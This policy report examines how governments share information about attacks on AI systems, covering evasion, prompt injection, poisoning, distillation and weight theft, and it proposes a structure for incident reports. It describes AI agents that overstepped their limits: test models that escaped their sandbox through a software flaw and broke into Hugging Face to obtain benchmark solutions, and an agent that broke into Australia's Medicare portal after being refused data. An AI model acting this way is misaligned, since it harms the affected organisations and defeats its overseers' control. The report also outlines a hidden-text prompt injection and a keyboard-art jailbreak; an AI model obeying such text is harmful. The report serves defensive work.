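# Information sharing between governments about attacks on AI systems

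## What an attack on an AI system is, and who learns of it

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate act to make the system misbehave, to copy or steal it, or to corrupt its data or the machines it runs on. Many AI systems that governments use share parts with systems elsewhere, such as a commercial model that anyone can rent, a free software library, or a public dataset. An attacker who finds a way into one system can often use the same method in other countries, so a government that has been attacked has knowledge that other governments could use. However, much of that knowledge is first recorded in the logs of private companies.

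### Kinds of attack

The simplest attack is an input designed to make the system get it wrong. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this evasion in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They describe a 2022 case in which, according to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face check of ID.me, a company that several US states used to verify benefit claimants. The scheme was worth $2.5 million and required no mathematics. Attackers on a commercial phishing detector also used simple methods, cropping, masking or blurring images rather than computing the fine distortions common in the research literature.

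Prompt injection is a similar attack on systems that run on language models. The attacker writes text that steers the model away from its operator's instructions, and either types it in directly or plants it in a web page, e-mail or document that the system will later read. In one direct version, the attacker draws a forbidden word out of keyboard characters. Chatbots that blocked the word in plain English gave the harmful answer when it was drawn this way.

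Data poisoning happens earlier, during training, when an attacker adds corrupted examples to the data a model learns from. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms, and an attacker who could feed it misleading samples could spoil the signatures.

An attacker can copy a model without breaking into any system. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by the US company Anthropic, accuses three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of hostile distillation, using thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from Anthropic's Claude models. A single query of this sort can look innocent, and only the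 volume and repetition of queries reveal the attack. This report includes hostile distillation because the US government treats it as theft and has warned other governments about it, though some may doubt that breaking a company's terms of service belongs in the same category as burglary.

An attacker can copy a model more completely by stealing its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Whoever holds the full set can run the model without its maker. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that the incentive to steal weights grows as models become more powerful and more costly to develop. In November 2026, Fireworks AI, a US company that runs models for other businesses, confirmed that intruders had accessed some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*).

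Fireworks also suffered an intrusion into the software and machines around a model. It was ordinary hacking of a company that happened to keep AI models. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that criminals attacked a cloud provider on 23 October, used it the next day to reach Fireworks' development machines, and ran their own workload there.

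### The Hugging Face intrusion

The richest public record concerns Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July. An autonomous AI agent system, the company wrote, had used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its processing machines, had collected credentials there, and had spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. (Despite the malicious dataset, this was no case of data poisoning. The dataset carried a way to run code, and no model learned anything from it.)

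Five days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, identified the attackers as its own models (OpenAI, 2026). It had been testing several of them on a hacking benchmark, with their usual refusals reduced and without direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, third-party software that the test machines used to download packages, and moved through OpenAI's research network to the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's solutions.

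Four pieces of knowledge came out of this, from different sources and at different times. Distinguishing them is useful because a government may be willing to share one but not another.

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attack could use, whether or not anyone has used it. Hugging Face found two ways to run code through its dataset processing and closed them itself. The Artifactory flaw could affect any organisation that ran the same software, and OpenAI reported it to the vendor. An incident is an event in which harm or unauthorised access occurred or nearly occurred. In this incident, a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials were accessed, but there was no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models.

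Indicators are technical traces that help others recognise the same attacker. Hugging Face extracted them from a log of more than 17,000 events. A list of network addresses would probably have gone out of date quickly, since the agents worked from short-lived sandboxes and kept moving their control points between public services. Their pattern of behaviour was a more lasting indicator. The security firm Elastic (2026) matched each stage of the published account to detection rules that its customers could switch on the same day.

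Working out who was responsible came last. On 16 July Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the agents, although its co-founder Clement Delangue suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, DW reported. OpenAI found out almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI's first post named GPT‑5.6 Sol, a model already on the market, and a more capable unreleased model. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published on 26 August, attributed the intrusion primarily to an internal research model.

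Hugging Face had fixed the vulnerabilities and advised its users to change their access tokens before it knew who the attacker was. A government could do the same. The attacker's identity is usually the most sensitive information it could share with another government, and defenders can do a lot without it.

### Attacks on AI and attacks by AI

The phrase "AI attack" can mean an attack on an AI system or an attack carried out by one. The distillation campaigns against Claude were only the first kind, because people ran them. An AI agent that emptied a bank's customer database would be only the second kind.

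The Hugging Face intrusion was both an attack by AI and an attack on an AI system, because AI agents carried it out and they entered through the data pipeline of a platform whose business is AI. Other acts in the same episode are harder to classify. OpenAI found that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, one of which served as a relay. If those services ran no AI, this part of the episode was an attack by AI but not on an AI system.

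The word "deliberate" in the definition does not fit this case perfectly because, according to OpenAI, nobody chose Hugging Face as a target. But the test prompted the models to find and exploit weaknesses, and each step of the break-in served that end. For warning others, it seems best to sort attacks by their victim, since Hugging Face had to fix the same vulnerabilities whoever had exploited them, as would any other platform with a similar data loader. When the attacker is an AI, however, a foreign government would next ask whether it is still running and who can switch it off. In this case only OpenAI could answer, and it said it had deactivated the research model.

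### Who sees an attack first

When a commercial model is attacked, it is usually a company that finds out, because the company keeps the logs. Anthropic traced the distillation campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and evidence of shared infrastructure, in some cases with corroboration from other firms that had seen the same actors. No ministry could have pieced that together from outside. But a government that depends on a company for this information will not hear about what the company has overlooked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

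Information then travels in two steps, from the company to its own government and from that government to a foreign one. The first step often works. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since it learned of the breach, according to an unnamed source in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. But companies have reason to be careful about what they volunteer. According to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August asking it to preserve its records of the incident, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 20 August. A company's lawyers may worry about such legal action even though it comes from state officials and not from the federal agencies that would warn an ally.

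The second step is slower and loses detail. In February 2026 OpenAI warned US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to replicate leading American models. About two months later, on 24 April, the State Department ordered its diplomats to raise the matter abroad, Satter (2026) reported for Reuters. The passages of the cable in GMA News' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts* name the accused companies and describe the dangers of models made this way, but they contain nothing that would help a foreign company spot a fraudulent account. Yet Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and "relevant authorities". A commentator at Lawfare thought the whole US response resembled the ineffective measures taken during twenty years of disputes over Chinese intellectual property theft.

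Where the second step does not happen, a foreign agency can still read what the company publishes. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), a bulletin from Thailand's computer emergency response team, summarised on 21 July what Hugging Face had posted five days earlier. This depends on the victim being as forthcoming as Hugging Face was. OpenAI took longer to publish a full account. Other AI companies were pressing it for details by late July, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI's 37-page technical report came out on 26 August, together with a 91-page analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

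Early reports are also often wrong. When Fireworks first disclosed its October breach, it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets; a month later it confirmed access to both. UA.NEWS's *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) describes how the news reached Notion, a software company that used Fireworks' services. Fireworks told its partners of the breach on the evening of 2 November, when developers believed that it had exposed only synthetic test data. A warning about real customer records followed on 6 November, and a confirmed list on 8 November. Notion, a paying customer, thus waited six days for a correct account. A foreign government that heard of the breach second-hand would presumably wait longer, or act on the first version.

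The armed force that operates a military AI system keeps its logs, so the state can learn of an attack without waiting for a company to report it. Researchers have made a road-sign classifier fail by putting black and white stickers on the signs. Suppose an air force discovers that similar markings on trucks hide them from its targeting software. It has no customers to warn, and the other side may not know that the trick worked. Telling an ally might help it avoid the same failure, but a leak would reveal a weakness that adversaries could exploit until it was fixed.

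That could be a long time. Vassilev and colleagues describe one study that circumvented thirteen existing defences against crafted inputs, and they note that hardening a model usually makes it less accurate on ordinary data. Hugging Face could publish once it had closed the hole. An air force with a fooled classifier may never reach that point. (An armed force that rents a commercial model is in between, with the company holding some of the evidence and the state the rest.)

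### Why a second government would want the report

The most obvious reason is that it may run the same model. Hugging Face itself analysed the attack with GLM‑5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, after hosted commercial models had blocked its requests. A prompt that works against such a model in one country should work against the same version in another.

Shared software is the next reason. Ferra.ru's *Крупнейшая ИИ-платформа подверглась атаке* reports that attackers compromised thousands of servers through one weakness in Ray, a tool for running AI workloads, and that Ray's maker, Anyscale, disputed that it was a vulnerability. Users abroad cannot count on a warning from a vendor who takes that view, and they cannot easily find such flaws themselves. *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency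 and the UK National Cyber Security Centre, notes that users typically lack the visibility or expertise to assess the risks in the systems they use.

Even a government with an entirely different model can learn from a reported attack, because an attack built against one model may succeed against another. This is called transfer. An attacker can exploit it by training a substitute model, using full access to the substitute's inner workings to develop an attack, and then trying that attack on the real target. Researchers got past the e-mail filter of the security company Proofpoint in much this way. Vassilev and colleagues report, as a partial explanation, that the boundaries between categories tend to overlap across different models trained for the same task. Success also depends on how vulnerable the target is to begin with and how complex the substitute is. Because transfer is not certain,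 a government that receives a report would need to try the attack on its own system to find out whether it works there.

Allied governments already give joint advice. Guidance from US, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies on protecting training data, described by Cybersecurity Dive, recommends digital signatures and screening for suspicious data. Governments can publish such advice because it exposes no particular victim. Details of a live attack need to be shared more carefully, and governments can do this in three ways. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means first telling those who can fix a weakness, then telling the public after an agreed delay. A standing information-sharing arrangement is a permanent channel through which members exchange indicators, incident reports and warnings. Most participants at a 2022 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre,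 and Stanford's cyber policy centre recommended this kind of arrangement to organisations that deploy AI. An incident channel is a direct line by which one government warns another, possibly a rival, of a serious event.

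## What a useful attack report contains

An attack report is a record of one attack, written for someone who did not see it. A report is useful if it helps the recipient recognise the attack, reproduce it or block it, and each of these requires different details. A malicious sender's address helps the recipient recognise the same attacker, but to test whether the attack would work on its own system, the recipient needs the malicious input or something close to it. Blocking an attack can require much less detail. For example, a ministry that learns that someone else's AI assistant could change delivery orders without anyone's approval can add an approval step to its own assistant the same day.

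### What to record

In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), the playbook guides AI providers, developers and adopters on voluntarily sharing information with the agency and its partners. CISA also meant the playbook's categories of information to suit critical infrastructure operators more widely. The playbook has two checklists, one for information that partners share proactively and one for information about a particular incident or vulnerability. It covers incidents in which AI is the victim, as Nelson (2026) noted in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a presentation at a workshop held by the US standards institute NIST.

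An incident report needs more detail than a general warning. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, built a portal where trusted contributors exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) lists the information that matters most for defence: the affected AI artefacts, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the defender detected the incident.

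The artefact is usually a model, and its name is rarely enough to identify it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, gives the example of Claude. It comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. To fix a flaw, developers need to know the model, the version, the means of access and the location, since local laws differ. A foreign government needs most of the same details to work out whether it runs the same system.

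The system is everything around the model, including the documents it reads, the tools it can operate and the accounts it uses. Amazon Web Services (2026) told the same NIST workshop that AI systems create service accounts, keys and access tokens that never appear in the inventories incident responders work from. When an attacker takes one over, the responders cannot tell how far the damage extends, and neither can the recipient of a report that omits these accounts and credentials.

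A report can leave out the attacker's name, as Hugging Face's first disclosure did. The same part of the report should include indicators and whatever the defender knows about the attacker's aim.

A hurried author is most likely to skip the detection heading, perhaps because it can be embarrassing. But if a ministry found an attack by luck, a recipient with similar monitoring should assume that it would miss the same attack. And if a log revealed the attacker, the recipient can search its own equivalent log for earlier cases. In *Thoughts*, a commentary on a CISA exercise that rehearsed an AI incident, Lucas argues that defenders gain more from detection than the usual emphasis on prevention suggests.

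A report should also have a date and mark which parts its author has confirmed. Fireworks' first account of its breach was wrong on the point that mattered most to its customers. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from an industry body of AI developers, warns against deadlines for formal notices to a regulator that are too short for thorough analysis. It distinguishes these notices from the continuing exchange of knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. A rough first version is fine for that exchange, as long as a second one follows.

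### Common names and a common format

Two agencies can describe the same attack so differently that nobody notices the match. One might write "hidden command in a PDF" and the other "document-based jailbreak", possibly in another language. MITRE maintains two catalogues that supply standard names. ATT&CK covers ordinary intrusions into computers and networks, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI. Both distinguish tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, from techniques, which are the methods for reaching them. For example, stealing a password is a technique that serves the tactic of gaining access to credentials.

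Most serious reports will need both catalogues, ATT&CK and ATLAS, because AI systems have the traditional weaknesses of software as well as new ones, as MITRE Engenuity (2024) pointed out. ATT&CK would cover most of the Hugging Face intrusion. ATLAS is needed when an attacker manipulates a model through its training data or its inputs.

ATLAS labels let a recipient see that five reports from four countries involve the same technique, and check which techniques its own defences cover. But the labels are coarse. Two prompt injections with the same label can be worded completely differently, so a filter for one may miss the other. ATLAS also changes quickly. According to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, an October 2025 update added 14 techniques for attacks on AI agents, and the November version had 16 tactics and 84 techniques. A report should therefore state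 which version it uses. Otherwise, an older report of the same attack may seem to describe a different one.

STIX is a format that lets software read a report. It breaks the report into separate objects, such as an indicator, a technique or an organisation, and records the links between them. For example, a link can record that a file hash (a short digital fingerprint of a file) indicates a particular technique. MITRE based its AI incident reports on a STIX 2.1 bundle, which is a set of these objects, and ATLAS is also available in STIX. A recipient can load a bundle into its security tools and search for a hash within minutes, without anyone retyping it. The report still needs a paragraph of prose to explain why the model followed the attacker's instructions.

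### What existing forms leave out

Longpre and colleagues compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The systems belong to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, security bodies such as CISA and MITRE, and public incident databases. The shortest form, one of OpenAI's, had seven fields. MITRE's had 53, and CISA's had 28 to 45. Much of the content overlapped, so researchers who found a flaw in several companies' models often had to enter largely the same information repeatedly.

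Some forms were long, but most asked for the model's name without its version, or left the reporter to add the version in free text. Only Google's form and the one from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University asked whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to. People who receive reports called this information critical for deciding what to deal with first. If the malicious text is already on social media, secrecy no longer protects anyone, and the recipient may have only hours to act.

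Organisations that receive reports also tend not to share them. Eight of the twelve systems had some way of coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when both companies' models could plausibly have the same vulnerability. The study found no machine-readable standard in common use among coordinating bodies that do share reports. STIX has not become that standard, probably in part because many AI reports concern harms unrelated to security.

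The study proposes its own form, also called FLARE-AI, with up to 30 fields, six of them required. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously, and the form then shows only the questions that apply. A third opening question screens out child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to submit. The reporter can send the completed form to several companies, agencies and databases at once in JSON-LD, a machine-readable format.

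FLARE-AI's designers have some interest in finding fault with the older forms, but their comparison of the fields seems solid because anyone can count them. Security researchers tried early prototypes on real flaws they had found, and the designers removed the points that confused them. Nobody has yet measured the effect on response times, so it is unknown whether FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed faster. The twelve forms also mostly serve outsiders who write to a company or a database, which differs from one ministry writing to another. Reports between ministries would probably also lack the version number, because a ministry that rents a model often knows little more than its name.

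### Why attacks on AI are hard to document

More than 400 people took part in NIST's workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, and NIST published its report on the discussions in November. (The report refers to "SI incidents" because the Trump administration calls AI super intelligence, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.)

AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, according to ExecutiveGov. Language models usually pick each word partly at random. An investigator who gives a malicious document to the assistant it compromised may see the assistant behave normally and wrongly conclude that the document was harmless. Kyriakos Lambros of the security firm Zenity argued that forensic work fails without a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident, according to NIST's *Speakers,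 Presenters, Panelists* (2026). This would presumably include the exact model version, its settings, its standing instructions and the documents it was using at the time.

The model may also have changed since the attack. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services described silent drift in a model's behaviour, which may not set off conventional alarms. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) lists data updates, retraining and incident response among the points in an AI system's life when things can go wrong. When responding to an incident, a ministry that repairs its assistant immediately may destroy its only chance to learn how the attack worked, but if it waits, it stays exposed. Saving a copy of the configuration before the repair would help, if the vendor allows it.

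A useful report also includes logs, but James Perry of the security company CrowdStrike described AI infrastructure as "ephemeral, often unlogged". Ordinary monitoring of networks and user accounts can miss a prompt injection, since the assistant uses its usual account and tools for the wrong purpose. The workshop's participants therefore wanted records of what happens inside the system between input and action. Such records may be scattered. An earlier NIST study, from March 2026, found fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*. The records often belong to a model provider, a reseller or a cloud company. Participants recommended contracts with audit rights and commitments to preserve evidence, and a government without such a contract may have little to put in a report.

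Good logs can be hard to share because the stored prompts and outputs may contain information a ministry wants to protect. A defence ministry's prompts, for example, might reveal where it is sending spare parts. The ministry would have to remove such details before sharing the log, and in doing so it may remove the line that explains the attack.

The malicious input is both the most useful and the most dangerous thing a report can contain. A working prompt injection may need only copying and pasting, whereas a network intrusion usually takes several steps and some skill to repeat. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of flaws would be a target for attackers looking for unpatched systems. One compromise is to share the text with its payload replaced, so that it tells the assistant to add a harmless word to its summary instead of interfering with deliveries. This tests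 whether the assistant obeys instructions in documents, but it is not quite the same test as the original, because a model may follow a harmless instruction more readily than a suspicious one.

The workshop's speakers still did not think incident response must start afresh. Lambros rejected both the view that AI is just more IT and the view that it needs a brand-new model, and Saul called it the same planning cycle with new assets. Lucas goes further and expects existing information-sharing arrangements to adapt to AI without much trouble. That seems right for indicators and stolen credentials, which are the same whether or not an AI model is involved. It is less convincing for prompt injection, where the recipient needs details that older forms did not cover. NIST plans to revise its incident response guide and examine whether its guidance on logs and information sharing needs to change,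 but it has set no deadlines.

### An example: the logistics assistant

Suppose a defence ministry uses an assistant, built on a commercial language model, to read suppliers' documents and prepare delivery orders. A packing list from a regular supplier contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to send a consignment of generator parts to a different address and leave the change out of its summary. The assistant does both. Three days later, depot staff ask where their parts are.

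The ministry's report might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | Hidden text in a supplier's packing list caused an assistant to redirect one delivery and omit the change from its summary |
| Status | Confirmed incident; second version of the report, with date |
| Detection | The depot missed its delivery after three days; no automatic alert |
| Model | Name, exact version and settings; runs on the vendor's machines; the ministry reaches it through a programming interface |
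| System | Converts e-mailed PDFs to plain text; can change the order database through a service account without human approval |
| Techniques | ATLAS: indirect prompt injection. ATT&CK: use of a valid account (the supplier's e-mail). Version numbers of both catalogues |
| Indicators | Hash of the PDF; false delivery address; an order change within seconds of the assistant reading a document |
| Attacker | Unknown; the supplier denies writing the text |
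| Attack input | Version with a harmless payload attached; security team holds the original |
| Test result | 18 successes in 50 trials with the original text. Success means that the assistant changed the address in a test copy of the database |
| Response | A clerk now approves every change of address |
| Missing evidence | The vendor kept no record of the assistant's intermediate steps |
| Disclosure | The supplier and the model's vendor know; nothing is public |
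| Handling | Whom the recipient may tell |

A recipient can use parts of the report without AI expertise. Its mail administrators can search for the hash, and its managers can copy the approval step. The recipient can also learn from the entry on missing evidence which record to demand from its own vendor before it needs one.

The case is easy to misclassify. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for "SI control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action produced by prompt injection counts as instructed, even though the instruction came from an adversary. The redirected delivery is therefore an ordinary cybersecurity incident in which the AI was the target. A recipient who read only that "an assistant changed an order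 without permission" might file it as a control incident and investigate the model's conduct, when the urgent task was to search the mail for more PDFs.

### Why "it worked" is not enough

It isn't enough for the report to state that the attack worked. The redirected order showed that it can, but one success in one trial is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 21% to 100%. Sean McGregor, director of the AI Incident Database, made the same point more generally in his abstract for the workshop, writing that incidents in isolation offer little insight into how likely they are to recur.

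So the ministry ran the attack 50 times, starting each trial afresh with the same model version and settings. It succeeded 18 times, or 36%. This is still only an estimate, because another 50 trials would probably give a slightly different number. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. With observed rate p, number of trials n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

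(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For p = 0.36 and n = 50, this gives 0.37 ± 0.13, or about 24% to 50%. If the ministry repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate.

An attack with a 36% success rate can be more effective than it sounds, because the attacker can send more than one document. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.64⁵, or about 89%.

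Recipients also need the count to judge a repair. Suppose the vendor adds a filter and the attack then succeeds in 12 trials out of 50. The rate has dropped from 36% to 24%, but the new interval runs from about 14% to 37%, and chance alone could easily produce a drop of that size. Without the original numbers, a recipient could not tell this weak evidence from a proven fix.

Finally, the count means little without a definition of success. If the ministry had counted every trial in which the assistant mentioned the new address, even to warn the clerk about it, the rate might have been much higher. Another government could then run the same test, count only completed changes, and believe its own model was safer.

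### What a recipient with a different model must retest

An allied ministry that receives the report may use another company's model. The false address, the hash and the approval step would be as useful to it as to anyone else. The 36% figure can't be assumed to apply to its model, because an attack that works on one model may not work as well on another.

The ally would first run the supplied text on its own assistant, with its own settings and standing instructions. Five trials would be too few, because even if its assistant were exactly as vulnerable as the first ministry's, all five would fail about 11% of the time (0.64⁵). Fifty trials without a success would be much better evidence, though the 95% interval for the attack's success rate would still reach about 7%. That rate would be far too high for an office that handles hundreds of suppliers' documents a week.

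If the original wording of a reported attack fails on another model, the government testing it should rewrite the text and try again, as an attacker who knew about that model would. The failure shows only that this wording doesn't work. Ideally, someone with experience attacking that model would do the rewriting.

The ally also has to test the parts around the model. Its PDF converter might discard white text, so the attack would fail because the instruction never reached the model. That protection would be lost if a supplier sent a spreadsheet instead, or if an update changed the converter. Testers can check whether the converter is blocking the attack by pasting the malicious text straight into the model's input and comparing the results. They should also check what the assistant can do once it follows the instruction. An assistant that can only draft orders for a clerk to sign is less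 dangerous than one that writes to the database, even if both follow the hidden text equally often.

Any result applies only to the version the ally tested. The ally would have to repeat the trials whenever the vendor updates the model, which the vendor may do without announcing it. Automatically testing the model on a small set of documents every week would catch some of these changes. It would also help if the ally sent the first ministry its own count of successful attacks, with the model version and its definition of success. Otherwise the first ministry cannot know whether the weakness is limited to the model it rents.

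## What governments are told, and what they may pass on

A government can share a report of an attack only if someone has told it about the attack and the law allows it to pass the information on. One of these conditions is often not met. Most laws on AI incidents apply only after serious harm, which many attacks on AI systems never cause. Few of these laws mention foreign governments.

### The Medicare portal

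An Australian case shows how slowly news of an attack can travel. An AI agent attacked an old web portal for health statistics. The target was not an AI system, but a report of an attack on a model could easily follow the same path.

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and turned to another. It broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion internally, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days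 after the intrusion.

The e-mail went to an address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff first noticed it in a daily inbox check almost 36 hours later, and began to verify the weakness only after the weekend. Services Australia told the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the e-mail arrived. The government thus added more than a week to OpenAI's own delay, which Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained was "way too long".

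The e-mail explained that the model, without an account or password, had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, and it included supporting evidence. It called this a "security vulnerability", but it was also an incident, because an agent had already used the weakness. An official sorting through tip-offs might have treated it more urgently if the e-mail had called it an incident.

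The published accounts mention no government that passed the information on. OpenAI wrote to the victim directly, and there is no sign that the US government warned Australia's. Other countries apparently learned of the break-in when Albanese announced it in New York in late September, though Australia may have told close allies privately. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that OpenAI's review had found activity on several Australian government sites, although the deputy prime minister said that the agent's dealings with three of them appeared entirely normal. Some other countries could have used an earlier warning, since a statistics office, for example, might have wanted to check its own logs.

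### Who has to report, and when

Most cybersecurity laws require the victim of an attack to report it, while the newer AI laws require the company that made the model or system to do so. The difference would have mattered in the Medicare case, because Services Australia did not know it was a victim until OpenAI told it.

| Law | Who tells whom | Deadline | Does an attack on a model count? |
|---|---|---|---|
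| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider tells a national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | Only if it leads to serious harm |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | Developer tells the EU's AI Office | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes under the code, including theft of weights |
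| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer tells the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer tells an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Much as in California |
| China, 2025 incident measures | Network operator tells its regulator, and in some cases the police | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | If damage to networks or data passes a threshold |
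| US, CIRCIA (pending) | Critical infrastructure company tells CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | If it substantially harms a system or the information on it |

The EU AI Act's general reporting duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed its main rules for these systems to December 2027 at the earliest. The act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, object that the word "irreversible" would exclude many failures that badly degrade a telephone network. The act exempts military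 systems, but even if it didn't, the redirected generator parts in the logistics assistant example would fall well short of the threshold.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the act calls models with systemic risk, have a different duty. Since August 2025 they have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The act's definition of a serious incident does not mention model theft. However, developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the act, and signatories promise to send an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. Because the code is voluntary, Europe's clearest commitment to report an attack on a model binds only the companies that sign the code.

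Since January 2026, California's law has required developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with the most computing power, to report certain incidents within 15 days. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and used them quietly for years, the developer would not have to report it to California. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much of this text but shortens the deadline to 72 hours.

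China has the shortest deadlines. Its measures, in force since November 2025, cover cybersecurity in general, so an attack on an AI system must be reported if it does enough damage. One threshold is a leak of personal data on a million people, and another is a direct loss of 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000). The operator's report should include clues such as the attack path and the vulnerability, which a foreign defender would also want. An operator with only an hour to report has very little time to find them, so its later reports will presumably be more useful than its first, as Fireworks' were.

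The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, but a duty to report cyber incidents is coming. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, and the rule that puts it into effect was still under White House review in November 2026. National Law Review expects the rule to apply from early 2027. It would cover companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, energy and finance, though most small businesses would be exempt. A company would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred, and send updates until the incident was fully resolved.

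The theft of model weights would probably be reportable under CIRCIA as a substantial loss of confidentiality, but a single altered delivery order probably would not be. Stickers that fool a camera may not count as an incident at all, since they give the attacker no access to any system.

India shows that a country can cover attacks on AI without an AI law. A 2022 order from its national computer emergency response team gives organisations six hours to report cyber incidents, and the order's list of incidents includes attacks on AI systems. Agarwal and Nene, who work at institutions under India's communications and defence ministries, do find a gap in Indian law. But it concerns failures that need no attacker, such as a model that slowly gets worse or treats some customers unfairly. (The EU's Cyber Resilience Act and China's 2021 vulnerability rules create further duties for makers of digital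 products.)

Suppose the Medicare break-in had been reportable under every law and OpenAI first learned of it on 12 August. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by 15 August, a five-day rule by 17 August, and California's 15-day rule by 27 August, all well before 10 September. But up to 54 of the 83 days had passed before OpenAI recorded the intrusion, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that time. In fact, California's law would not have applied, because the agent injured nobody. Even a prompt report would have gone to an office in Sacramento, New York or Brussels, which would then have had to tell the Australian government.

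### Passing a report abroad

The EU has the clearest rule on what governments may pass on. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but it lets the Commission and member states exchange such information with regulators outside the EU if they have an arrangement with the other country that guarantees adequate confidentiality. A regulator is often not the body that defends government networks, so it might have to forward the report to another agency. Inside the EU, a separate cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, requires authorities to inform other affected member states of a significant incident where appropriate.

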